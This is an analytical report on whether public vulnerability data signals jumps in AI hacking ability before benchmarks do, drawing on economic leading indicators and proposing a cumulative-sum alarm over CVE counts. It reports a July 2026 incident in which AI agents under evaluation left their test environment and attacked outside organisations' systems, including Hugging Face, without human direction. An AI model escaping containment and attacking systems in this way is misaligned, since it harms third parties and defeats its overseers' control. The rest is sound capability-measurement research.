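In 2024 an observer could easily have known that AI was finding software flaws, because the developers of tools such as Google's Big Sleep announced it. No statistic would have shown this, since AI accounted for only a few of the tens of thousands of CVE records. Field data's one-month lead in finding flaws also means little. For confirming flaws, Lbath and colleagues date the benchmark result to April 2024 and the result on real software to May, so the benchmark came first.

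The total CVE count failed more clearly as an early indicator in 2025. XBOW's results, which showed that agents could find flaws without help, appeared in June, but the year's CVE total grew by only 21%, and the count for January 2026 was just 9% above the monthly average for January to October 2025. Seven months after XBOW's results, the count was still growing at about its usual pace.

The June 2025 date is a little uncertain because XBOW's staff checked the agent's reports before sending them. If they excluded XBOW, Lbath and colleagues would date unattended discovery to August 2025, when researchers described a system for Android apps that confirmed 97% of the previously unknown flaws it reported. Under either date, someone who followed individual AI systems would have noticed the change within weeks.

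AISI's benchmark evidence was early but hard to interpret. Solving an expert-level puzzle in April 2025 didn't prove that a model could find flaws in real software, and AISI didn't publish its summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, until December.

### What maintainers noticed in early 2026

The OpenSSL announcement of 27 January is the best example of field data that an outsider could have used. It showed that AI could find twelve flaws in code that experts had searched for decades, which a reader could not have learned from any benchmark score that winter.

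A careful observer might still have waited, because one company's work on one target could be a special case. More evidence came in March, when HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new reports because, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, people were finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. By 3 April, maintainers of several major projects had publicly described the same improvement. That is probably the earliest an outsider could have been confident that the change was general and caused by AI.

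Anthropic had published the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 eight weeks earlier, on 5 February, but they weren't very informative. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the model solved essentially all of them when it had 30 attempts. Its system card, which AI World quotes, called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". A reader would have learned more from the 500 flaws that Anthropic's red team had used the model to find in real software.

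Claude Opus 4.6 also cannot explain everything the maintainers saw, because some noticed better reports in late 2025 or at the start of 2026, before its release. These reports must mostly have come from older models whose scores were already public, such as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The benchmarks had therefore measured the models before the reports improved, and the reports showed what people could do with those models once they had good tools.

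Benchmarks also revealed a general speed-up, but the public heard about it late. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models could complete at about eight months. In February 2026, AISI internally revised this to 4.7 months. It published the new figure only in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The revision is large. If task length doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

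2^(12/d),

which is 2.8 for eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months.

British officials who could see the February estimate did not need field data. Everyone else could have suspected a speed-up from maintainers' accounts in early April, about a month before AISI published its figure. Field data is therefore of some use to outsiders as an early indicator when a government institute tests models but publishes slowly, though the institute could remove the need for it by publishing sooner.

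### Mythos Preview in March and April

An outsider could hardly have recognised the March rise in the partners' disclosures before 7 April, when the announcement gave both the cause of the rise and the benchmark scores.

Field data might have been more useful for judging how big the improvement was. CyberGym scores were nearly at their limit by then, and AISI first tested a checkpoint saved before training finished. Epoch AI found that this early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, which is one reason some commentators thought Anthropic had exaggerated. The finished version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3. It was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which had plenty of room for higher scores, came out in May.

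The count of severe flaws published by the 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracks was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. An analyst watching those organisations could have seen the April figure at the start of May, a week or two before the harder benchmarks appeared. But Epoch AI published the count and its benchmark index together, in an article on 11 June.

The article also explains why the count was inconclusive. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure how well a model exploits known flaws, while CVE records mostly reflect how many flaws people discover. Epoch AI found no public benchmark of discovery on which the best models still had room to improve. Models could easily have improved sharply at writing exploits but only steadily at discovering flaws, and heavy spending by the Glasswing partners could have produced the surge in records.

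There is some evidence that field data moved before the benchmarks. AISLE showed eight models a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as an important Mythos discovery. All eight recognised it, including a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But recognising a flaw in code that someone has selected is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system.

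Epoch AI also points to curl, where Mythos Preview found only one new vulnerability, and suggests that older AI tools had already found everything else it could have found. That seems too strong, because the next version of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, so the Mythos scan probably missed quite a few flaws that others found. The scan is better evidence of how much a single run can miss than of how many flaws were left.

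Mythos Preview was clearly much better than older models at writing exploits. Evidence from the Glasswing companies suggests that it was also better at finding vulnerabilities, but nobody knows how much older models would have found with the same budget.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to measure how far field data trails benchmarks. Several groups have estimated how many months these models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

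| Estimate | Based on | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Its own tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Its own tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Benchmark index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Real software, most results correct | about 10 months |
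| Lbath and colleagues | Real software, results as accurate as an expert's | about 14 months |

AISI's two rows come from its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and the October estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

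The delays that Lbath and colleagues measured on real software are two to six months longer than the one they measured on benchmarks, probably because someone has to build tools around a new model, search real code, get the results confirmed and write them up. Evaluators can score a model on a benchmark within days. The researchers therefore treat the longer figures as upper limits. In one case they document in detail, an open-weight system could plan the whole search for flaws on a benchmark in May 2025 but did so on real software only in November.

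Open-weight models may also be less capable than their public test scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks of general ability and finds that the public ones understate how far behind open models are by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of hacking tests, open-weight models reach a given level somewhat later than their scores indicate, and part of the two to six months is due to inflated scores rather than a delay in the field data.

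The measured lag between models also depends on the kind of test. In AISI's exercises, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives more weight to the exercises because it has many more of them.

An observer could have relied on benchmarks alone to judge GLM 5.3, the model that came closest to Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out in August, and in September Anthropic published a comparison in which it built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. If both made the same number of attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, placed GLM 5.3 about four months behind the best US models.

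There is less field evidence for open-weight models. In April, Chrome's developers confirmed flaws reported by an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. In October, researchers found that 94.5% of the reports on a company's code produced with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, were correct. In both cases the finders named their model. CVE totals were rising steeply throughout this period, so an analyst who saw only the totals couldn't have separated the effect of open-weight models from that of better closed ones.

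Prices may eventually make the spread of these models easier to see. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the cheapest model made the least progress. A model that is months behind could still produce a large rise in the number of flaws found if it costs a small fraction as much to run.

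### What benchmark scores leave out

Saturation was the benchmarks' biggest weakness in this period. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a co-founder of Armadin, which tests its clients' systems by attacking them with AI, as saying that the public security benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Armadin's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. This fits the timing of the maintainers' reports. When scores can't go any higher, the real flaws that models find may be the only public evidence that they are still improving.

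AISI ran into the same limit. Only six of its exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can therefore say that the model exceeded the earlier trend, but not by how much. AISI restricts models to 2.5 million tokens per exercise to keep scores comparable over the years. Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

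Token caps greatly affect scores. In the Lyptus study, raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens lengthened the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. A criminal or a software company may spend far more than the testers did, so real-world results can exceed the published score without any new model.

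A model can also score badly because it stops early. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 exercises, fewer than half as many as the older Claude Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each exercise, compared with 67 for the older model. The newer model probably gave up or refused more often, so its score is weak evidence of what it could have done. Lee and Brumley criticise time limits and limit turns instead, because some models on ExploitGym took about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours.

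Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. Most security benchmarks use flaws that already have public patches, and sometimes public exploits, which a model may have seen in training. Wang and colleagues' AI judge rejects solutions that reproduce a known exploit, but it can't rule out that a model remembers something else helpful about the flaw.

Scores may also overstate the danger to well-protected organisations. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for an intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack, which shows that it can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has a way in. AISI says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

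In one case, the first evidence of a new level of ability came from events outside testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws without human direction. Lbath and colleagues use this incident to date the highest level on their scale, at which an agent chooses its own targets, and they list no earlier benchmark result at that level. But the victims' logs alone would have shown only an intrusion, and it took investigations by OpenAI, Hugging Face and the evaluator METR to establish what the agents had done.

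### Testing models on live software

A model that discovers a flaw in current software can't be recalling the answer, because nobody has published it. The discovery is also more convincing evidence of capability than solving a puzzle. But Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that such finds are a poor way to compare models, because the result depends on the chosen software, the timing, the tools, the operator and luck, and the flaw can't be reused as a fair test once it is public.

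Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, tries to combine the strengths of both approaches. In its benchmark FrontierCyber, introduced in June 2026, models attack real phones, routers, databases and online services with their normal defences on. Irregular sets the starting position, tools, budget and goal, such as reading a phone's messages or running code on a server, but it doesn't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. Each model therefore faces the same conditions, and a hidden piece of data proves whether it reached the goal.

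The testers also look for partial success. On one phone, for example, they installed an app with a unique name that a web browser has no legitimate way to access. If a model with access only to the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the final goal.

Nobody knows in advance how hard each challenge is, or whether it has a solution. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as how thoroughly others have searched the software, then revises the estimate after seeing how the models perform. A single failure is hard to interpret, so the company judges a model by its results across many challenges.

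In the first runs, models found previously unknown flaws, including several that, chained together, gave a model access to private information on a phone. Newer generations of models did measurably better, according to Irregular, but its introduction of the benchmark gave no scores, so outsiders couldn't yet check how large the improvements were.

Live software also changes, which makes it harder to track models' progress over time. Developers fix flaws, and other researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore warns against comparing a model tested in June with another tested in September, even on the same versions of the software, because a flaw that was secret in June may be public by September. To measure progress, testers would have to rerun the old model alongside each new one, with the same budget.

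## What economic leading indicators teach

Economists have tried for almost ninety years to spot turns in the economy early by combining many noisy data series. Their indexes contain useful information but usually look more reliable in hindsight than they were at the time. The causes of their failures would also affect a security indicator, and some already have.

### How economists choose a series

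The first list of leading indicators appeared in 1938, when the US economy was shrinking and people wanted to know when it would recover. Mitchell and Burns compiled it in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (reprinted 1961) by studying the timing of past recoveries in 487 statistical series. They kept the 21 they trusted most, but warned that even these had led recoveries by varying intervals.

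Geoffrey Moore of the National Bureau updated the list in 1950 and 1960. In 1966, Moore and the government statistician Julius Shiskin added a system for scoring candidate indicators. The US government began publishing the indicators in 1961 and handed them to the Conference Board in 1995.

The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* lists six tests for a series. The series must follow the business cycle closely, lead it by a fairly consistent interval, and have an economic reason for the lead. Its data must also be reliably collected, reasonably smooth from month to month, and promptly published. Few series pass when economists apply the tests strictly, and none fully passes all six. The tests don't require revisions to be small, though that matters to anyone who has to use the figures when they are first published.

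Consistent timing is hard to achieve even with a combined index. According to the handbook, the Conference Board's leading index turned down 8 to 20 months before recessions and turned up one to ten months before recoveries. A warning that a recession will start in 8 to 20 months is useful, but it is too imprecise for planning a factory.

Security data has the most trouble meeting the requirement that a leading indicator have an economic reason to lead. Building permits lead construction because builders need a permit before they start work. Security records have no such reason to precede a new AI capability, but they do have reason to precede published test scores or official recognition of it. This makes them similar to the monthly figures that economists use to estimate current output before the official figures come out.

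### How the index works

The leading index combines ten series. The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* gives the procedure, which starts with the monthly percentage change in each series:

x = 200 × (this month − last month) / (this month + last month).

This formula divides the change between two months by the average of their values instead of by the first month's value. A 1% rise followed by a 1% fall therefore returns the series exactly to where it started, which doesn't happen with the usual formula.

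Some series fluctuate much more than others, so the Conference Board weights each one in inverse proportion to its volatility. If v is the standard deviation of a series' monthly changes, its weight is 1/v divided by the sum of 1/v over all the series.

A made-up index with two series shows the effect:

| | Building permits | Weekly working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Last month | 104 | 39.8 |
| This month | 96 | 40.2 |
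| Change | −8% | +1% |
| Standard deviation of monthly changes | 4% | 1% |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Contribution to the index | −1.6 | +0.8 |

The contributions add up to −0.8. The weights put both changes in standard deviations, so permits count as having fallen by two and hours as having risen by one. Without the weights, the fall in permits would have made the rise in hours negligible.

The Conference Board then adds a constant so that the leading index has the same long-run trend as its index of current activity. If the constant is 0.1, the index changes by −0.7% this month. An index that stood at 100 moves to

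100 × (200 − 0.7) / (200 + 0.7) ≈ 99.3.

The weights depend only on how much a series moves, with steadier series weighted more heavily, which would be a problem with security data. For example, GitHub grants a nearly constant share of requests for CVE identifiers, so that series would get an enormous weight even though it provides almost no information about AI.

The Conference Board also publishes a diffusion index, the percentage of components that are rising. If seven of the ten rise, the index is 70. It helps show whether a single component is behind a change in the total. In 2026, CVE counts rose at about two thirds of the largest issuers, equivalent to a diffusion index of about 67. The surge was therefore fairly broad, even though six issuers supplied most of it.

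### Dating the event afterwards

The National Bureau's committee uses judgement to date the peaks and troughs of the US business cycle. Its former chair Robert Hall explained, in a passage the handbook quotes, that any single measure would have special problems just when it mattered most.

*A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) puts the committee's usual delay at 6 to 18 months. One reason to wait is that the data get revised. In November 2026, an annual revision lowered the growth of US industrial production since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026).

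Between the committee's decisions, economists use a coincident index as a monthly reference. It combines four series that the committee also relies on heavily: employment, personal income, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2003, *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*). Up to 2000, the index matched the committee's dates exactly at eight of 13 turning points and was never off by more than three months.

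Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks is the closest thing to a coincident index for AI hacking ability, and new models can be measured against its trend. But it lacks a flaw-discovery benchmark on which the best models can still improve, so it could miss a jump in flaw discovery, the ability that CVE records mostly reflect.

Other candidates have different faults. Release dates are exact, but they record when people got access to a model, which may be months after its developer first had it. The autonomy levels that Lbath and colleagues describe cover real software, but much of the evidence for them is field data. Using field data to date a jump and then asking whether field data moved first would be circular.

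A better reference would copy the National Bureau's procedure. A panel of testers could keep copies of old models and, a year or so later, run old and new ones on the same private tasks with the same budget. It could then give each jump in capability two dates, one for when the developer had the model and one for when outsiders could use it. The delay would do no harm, because the dates would be for checking the indicator, not for giving warnings. But the panel would need the developers' help, since only they know when a model first reached a given level.

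### Better in hindsight than on the day

Until 1991, economists mostly tested the leading index on revised data. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) used the provisional figures that forecasters had at the time and found that the forecasts became substantially worse. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim, the revised index helped to predict industrial production but the original one did not.

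Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that changes to the index's components were the main cause. If economists replace a series that failed to signal the last recession with one that would have signaled it, the index's past record looks better, even though the index forecasters used at the time did not include the new series.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who worked on the index at the Conference Board, disagree. They found that the people maintaining it had mostly changed components to get better or faster data. They concede, though, that the new list of components in 1996 removed two false signals from the historical record, and that some bias is possible. Their tests, which ran to 2002, used the index as originally published, including its changes in components. It still improved forecasts of the coincident index over those based only on that index's past values. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting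 with leading indicators* (2011) also found that the leading index helped predict industrial production up to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009.

The later tests don't refute the 1991 result, because they cover different years and McGuckin and Ozyildirim also forecast a broader measure of the economy. Together, the studies suggest that the index was somewhat useful in real time, but that tests on revised data had exaggerated its usefulness.

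A security analyst could easily make the mistake that Diebold and Rudebusch suspected, because anyone building a panel of CVE issuers today knows that GitHub may have backfilled old advisories in early 2026 and that Linux began numbering thousands of fixes in 2024. Leaving out both issuers gives the panel a cleaner history, but an observer in 2024 would have seen the surge in Linux records and might well have raised an alarm. A fair test would use the list of issuers that an analyst could have justified at the time, along with copies of the CVE catalogue from that time.

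### The recession that looked different

Stock and Watson's index failed for another reason. Their 1989 paper, *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, used newer statistical methods to build a leading index and a "Recession Index", which estimated the probability of a recession six months ahead. They chose seven leading series from 55 candidates.

The new leading index did very well at first, with forecast errors from October 1988 to April 1990 less than half as large as in the data that Stock and Watson had used to build it. The economy peaked in July 1990, but on data up to June, the model gave only a 5% chance of recession for each month from August to the following February. In August it predicted growth at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but activity fell at a rate of 7.3%. The model's estimate of the chance that a recession had already begun reached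 80% only with November's data.

Stock and Watson checked whether the fault lay in their definition of a recession, the complexity of the model or data revisions, but none of these made much difference. The revisions, for example, typically changed the forecasts by less than 0.4 percentage points. The problem was the choice of series. The model treated short-term interest rates above long-term ones as a warning, and that pattern had appeared before the recessions that began in 1973, 1980 and 1981, but in July 1990 short-term rates were slightly below long-term ones.

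The 1990 recession also had a different cause. Stock and Watson's *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* attributes it to a sharp fall in consumer spending after Iraq invaded Kuwait and oil prices shot up. Almost all of the 45 series they examined afterwards had performed badly. Building permits, consumer expectations and a few others had given a warning, but Stock and Watson admit that it would have been hard to know beforehand which ones to trust.

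Eighteen good months had therefore shown that the model could forecast ordinary growth, but they gave very little evidence about whether it would catch the next break. A security indicator built on the surge of 2026 would have the same weakness. It would respond to AI that finds many flaws in ordinary code, because that is what happened in 2026, but it would have missed a different kind of discovery, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December.

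### A recession signal without a recession

The Conference Board's index has also given false alarms. In December 2022, the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* projected that a recession would begin around the end of that year or in early 2023, but none did. The index still kept falling, and in January 2024 it dropped for the 23rd month in a row, to its lowest level since April 2020.

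The Conference Board withdrew its recession signal in February 2024 even though its leading index was still falling (Reuters, *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession*, 2024). The signal also depends on how widespread a decline is, and six of the index's ten components had made positive contributions over the previous six months.

One explanation is that the index measures the wrong parts of the economy. The research firm NDR, quoted by Business Insider, counts five components that track goods, three that track finance, and only one, unemployment claims, that tracks services. Services make up most of the US economy. After the pandemic, people shifted their spending from goods back to services, so the goods series fell while the overall economy grew. Nationwide's *Caught in the LEI* adds that the pandemic and the policies that followed may have distorted several components.

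The formula probably made the problem worse. Most components enter the index as monthly changes, but the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates enters as a level. A negative gap therefore pulls the index down every month, even if it is no longer widening. The Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024) lists the negative gap as one of the reasons for the index's fall in January.

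If five economic indicators that all track goods fall together, they are weaker evidence of a downturn than five unrelated indicators would be. Security data also overlap a lot. GitHub's private vulnerability reports, its requests for CVE identifiers and its published CVE records follow many of the same flaws through three stages. A single wave of reports would be enough to raise all three, so a rise in all three is not three independent pieces of evidence.

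### Counting searches instead of patients

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of an indicator based on online behavior. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually published the official figures with a lag of about two weeks, while Google could see searches immediately.

Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 flu data points from the CDC and kept the best matches. With that many candidates, some will match by luck. If one unrelated term in 10,000 did, there would be 5,000 false matches. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which rise in winter just as flu does. The first version of their model then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual season.

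Google revised the model, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC figures would have been more accurate.

The errors more likely came from Google's changes to its search engine than from news coverage. In 2011 and 2012, Google began suggesting further searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led more people to look up flu treatments and so changed the behaviour that its own model relied on. News coverage may have frightened some healthy people into searching, but it can't explain two years of errors.

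The same could happen to counts of security reports. If a popular coding tool started offering a security scan by default, its users would report more flaws even if the underlying model had not improved. The increase would look like a jump in capability to an analyst who didn't know about the new default.

The searches did contain useful information. Used alone, they gave an average error about 56% larger than that of a projection from old CDC figures, but combining the two gave an error about 25% smaller than the projection's. Field data will probably also be more useful alongside benchmarks than in place of them. An indicator that can't improve on a simple extension of the benchmark trend isn't worth the effort.

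### When people change their behaviour

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, gives a general reason why forecasts fail when policy changes. People adapt to the new policy, so a statistical relation that held under the old one may disappear. Moore had given a simpler warning about leading indicators in 1961, when he wrote that "new policies and events can alter what is initially indicated".

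The relation between an indicator and what it predicts can also shift without any single decision causing it. In 2012 the Conference Board replaced the money supply in its leading index with a measure of credit conditions, citing structural changes in the US economy since the 1980s.

The Linux kernel's private security list is an example of the Lucas critique. After the project redirected AI-found bugs to its public lists in May 2026, the number of private messages no longer indicated how many bugs people were finding.

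Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that once people are rewarded or punished according to a statistic, they will find ways to change it without changing what it is supposed to measure.

CVE counts would be easy to manipulate. Suppose a company uses its own AI product to find 60 flaws in its software, of which 20 are serious. The CVE Program expects it to disclose the 20 but lets it decide about the rest. The company can triple its count by publishing all 60 to advertise its product, or publish only the 20 if it fears that a high count will lead the government to restrict the product.

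A flaw's age is harder to fake, at least in open-source software, because anyone can look up when a programmer added the faulty line. A company could still raise the count of old flaws found by running its tools on old code. But it would have to find real flaws there, which is the ability the indicator is meant to detect.

### How the security series compare

The ratings below apply the economists' main criteria, plus small revisions, to the five kinds of security data. "Early" means before benchmark scores come out.

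| Series | Reason to move early | Consistent timing | Smoothness | Prompt publication | Small revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE counts (vendors' own severe flaws) | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Severe flaws at least ten years old | Good | Unknown | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Fuzzing crashes | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Unknown |
| Acceptance rates | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
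| Attack data | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |

As an indicator, old severe flaws do best on the criterion where statistical techniques cannot correct a weakness. Their practical problems are that the monthly numbers are small and many records lack an age or a severity score. There has been only one surge, so nobody can judge whether their timing is consistent.

CVE counts are the most convenient series, but their timing is poor because disclosure rules and release schedules keep changing.

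There is no reason to expect the acceptance rate to move early, since it can fall while AI improves. The number of confirmed reports would be a better indicator. Attack data are the worst overall, because attackers have so little need to use or reveal new flaws. Data on fuzzing crashes are smoother and arrive quickly, but this hardly helps because they depend so little on AI.

### Too few jumps to learn from

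Economists can test an index on many recessions. The Conference Board's handbook describes a rule, based on the depth and breadth of declines, that signaled all six US recessions from 1960 to 1991. The rule also gave one clear false signal, in 1966, and two borderline ones.

Even six successes prove less than they seem to. An indicator that catches only 61% of recessions in the long run would catch six in a row with probability

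0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05,

or about one time in 20. Stock and Watson, who had a similar number of recessions to work with, warned that there were too few turning points to measure error rates reliably.

AI offers far fewer cases for testing an indicator than economics does. The release of Claude Mythos Preview is the only jump in hacking ability with strong benchmark support. A coin toss would have had an even chance of catching it, so one success can't show that an indicator is reliable.

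Economists can test whether a leading index predicts the ends of recessions as well as their starts. A jump in AI capability may not have a similar reversal to test, because developers keep the model and others eventually build similar ones. A long fall in the leading index is a reason to expect weaker growth, but security counts could fall for a long time only because old flaws were running out.

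Analysts can find more test cases by looking for changes in the pace of progress, much as economists study slowdowns that stop short of a recession. They can also check whether the indicator moves again when open-weight models reach a level that closed models reached months earlier. These cases would overlap a good deal, though, because the same few models and news affect most of the people who search for flaws.

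## Building and testing a combined security indicator

Analysts could build a combined indicator from public records today, and it would have raised an alarm in spring 2026. The date would have depended mainly on how many flaws they treated as normal. With one forecast as the baseline, the alarm would have come at the beginning of April, and with another, at the beginning of June. Only the April alarm would have come before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and it would have come that early because its baseline was too low.

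### What to count

A combined indicator would naturally start with the number of severe flaws that vendors and projects disclose in their own software. Several steps would make this count a better guide to AI capability, but public data support some much better than others.

| Step | Data that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the panel of issuers | CVE records by issuer | A full list of organisations with early access to restricted models |
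| Date each flaw | Publication and reservation dates | The date of discovery |
| Remove backfill | Dates of GitHub's own advisories | The date most other flaws first became public |
| Count severe flaws | Issuers' severity scores | Scores for about 9% of recent records |
| Count old flaws | Release histories of Linux and some other software | The age of most other flaws |
| Adjust for effort | Names of some finders | Time, money and computing spent, and the tool used |
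| Measure breadth | Monthly counts for each issuer | Nothing essential |

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) has a sensible rule for choosing the panel. It includes vendors of widely used products and major open-source projects if they have published at least 50 CVE records since 2020, which gives 17 vendors and four projects. An operator could apply this rule each January, using only records from earlier years, and keep the list fixed for the rest of the year. A sudden increase in a company's CVE records would then not add it to the panel mid-year.

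The alarm has to use publication dates because reservation dates are too erratic. Reservation dates are still a useful check. If most newly published identifiers were reserved many months ago, the issuer is probably clearing a backlog.

Backfill is easiest to remove at GitHub, where an analyst can drop any CVE record that appeared long after GitHub's own advisory. Other unwanted records are harder to spot. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) compares the 48,175 CVE records of 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that the commercial database VulnDB tracked that year. VulnDB covers every CVE record, so at least 4,000 of the records did not describe a distinct flaw. If that share stayed at 8%, it would not affect the alarm, which responds only to changes.

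Some CVE records have no severity score because, as SC Media notes, the CVE Program doesn't require issuers to supply one. In Epoch AI's data, 2% of the records from March 2026 have no score, compared with 9% of those from November. If the unscored November records are severe as often as the others, that month's count of severe flaws will rise from 7,995 to about 8,750.

Adjusting for effort can easily do more harm than good. If the indicator were the number of flaws divided by the number of finders, it would have fallen by about a fifth in 2026, during the largest surge on record, because the number of finders grew faster than the number of records crediting them. Better tools probably brought in many of those finders, so dividing by their number also removes that effect of the tools. The operator should instead publish the number of finders next to the indicator.

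The operator can measure breadth with a diffusion measure, the share of panel members whose number of severe flaws grew faster than the panel's normal rate. If nothing has changed, about half the members will exceed that rate by chance. With 21 members that vary independently, 15 or more would exceed it only about 4% of the time. The operator should also report how much of the increase came from the largest contributor. In Gamblin's comparison of early 2025 and early 2026, GitHub supplied most of the growth, even though six of the eight issuers published more than before.

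### Recording the tool that found the flaw

The most valuable missing information is which tool was used to find a vulnerability. The CVE record format already lets an issuer credit a tool as well as people, but the credit is optional and can be worded freely.

A better field would offer a fixed set of answers, such as "no AI", "AI helped", "AI found it alone" and "unknown". Where AI took part, the finder would add the model's name, its version and the month of discovery. The version matters because "Claude" could mean a model from 2024 or Mythos Preview. The month of discovery would let analysts correct for flaws not yet published.

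Getting hundreds of issuers to fill in a new field would probably be slow, so a survey could come first. Each month the operator could draw 200 severe records at random and ask the finders what they had used. If 60% had used AI, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a rise to 75%. Missing answers would be a bigger problem than the sample size. More than half of this year's records name no finder, so the operator would have to ask the issuers about those.

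### An alarm that adds up small excesses

An alarm that considers one month at a time will miss a run of moderate increases and go off whenever issuers publish a large batch. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a rule that factories use to monitor production, deals better with both problems. It adds up the amounts by which the count exceeds the baseline:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − mₜ − k).

Here xₜ is the number of records in month t, mₜ is the number expected, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The sum can't fall below zero, so a quiet period doesn't offset a later surge. This is useful because published flaws often dip only because people are on holiday or ill, according to Help Net Security. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h, and the operator then resets S to zero.

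The monthly totals of 2025 had a standard deviation of about 590 records. Reasonable settings for 2026 would therefore be an allowance of 300, or half a standard deviation, and a threshold of 2,400, or four standard deviations. A lower threshold gives faster warnings but more false ones:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the count rises by 600 a month | If it rises by 1,200 a month |
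|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 3 years | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1,800 | 10 years | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2,400 | 28 years | 8 months | 3 months |
| 3,000 | 78 years | 10 months | 4 months |

These averages assume that monthly values are independent and normally distributed. Real CVE counts come in batches and drift upwards, so false alarms would be much more common. Watching many series also produces more false alarms. If each of 21 issuers had its own alarm that went off falsely once every 28 years, the operator would get a false alarm about every 16 months.

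### One surge, two baselines

From January to April 2026, issuers published 20,293 records, 46% more than the 13,873 that Gamblin gives as the February forecast. But that February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, announced a median forecast of 59,427 records for the year. A third of that is 19,809, which the actual count exceeded by only about 2%.

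The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the alarm:

| Month | Records | Gamblin's baseline | Cumulative sum | FIRST's median, spread evenly | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,283 | 3,338 | 645 | 4,952 | 0 |
| February | 4,420 | 3,320 | 1,445 | 4,952 | 0 |
| March | 5,930 | 3,651 | 3,424 | 4,952 | 678 |
| April | 5,660 | 3,564 | 5,220 | 4,952 | 1,086 |

With Gamblin's baseline, the sum passes the threshold of 2,400 in March, so the alarm would have gone off at the start of April. With FIRST's median, the sum doesn't pass the threshold until May, when issuers published 6,824 records and the sum reached 2,658.

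Gamblin also attributes the lower baseline to FIRST, but it adds up to 43,757 records for the year. It can't be the forecast that FIRST announced, because FIRST (2026) expected more than 50,000 records for the first time. The lower baseline even implied a decline from the same four months of 2025, when issuers published 15,941 records.

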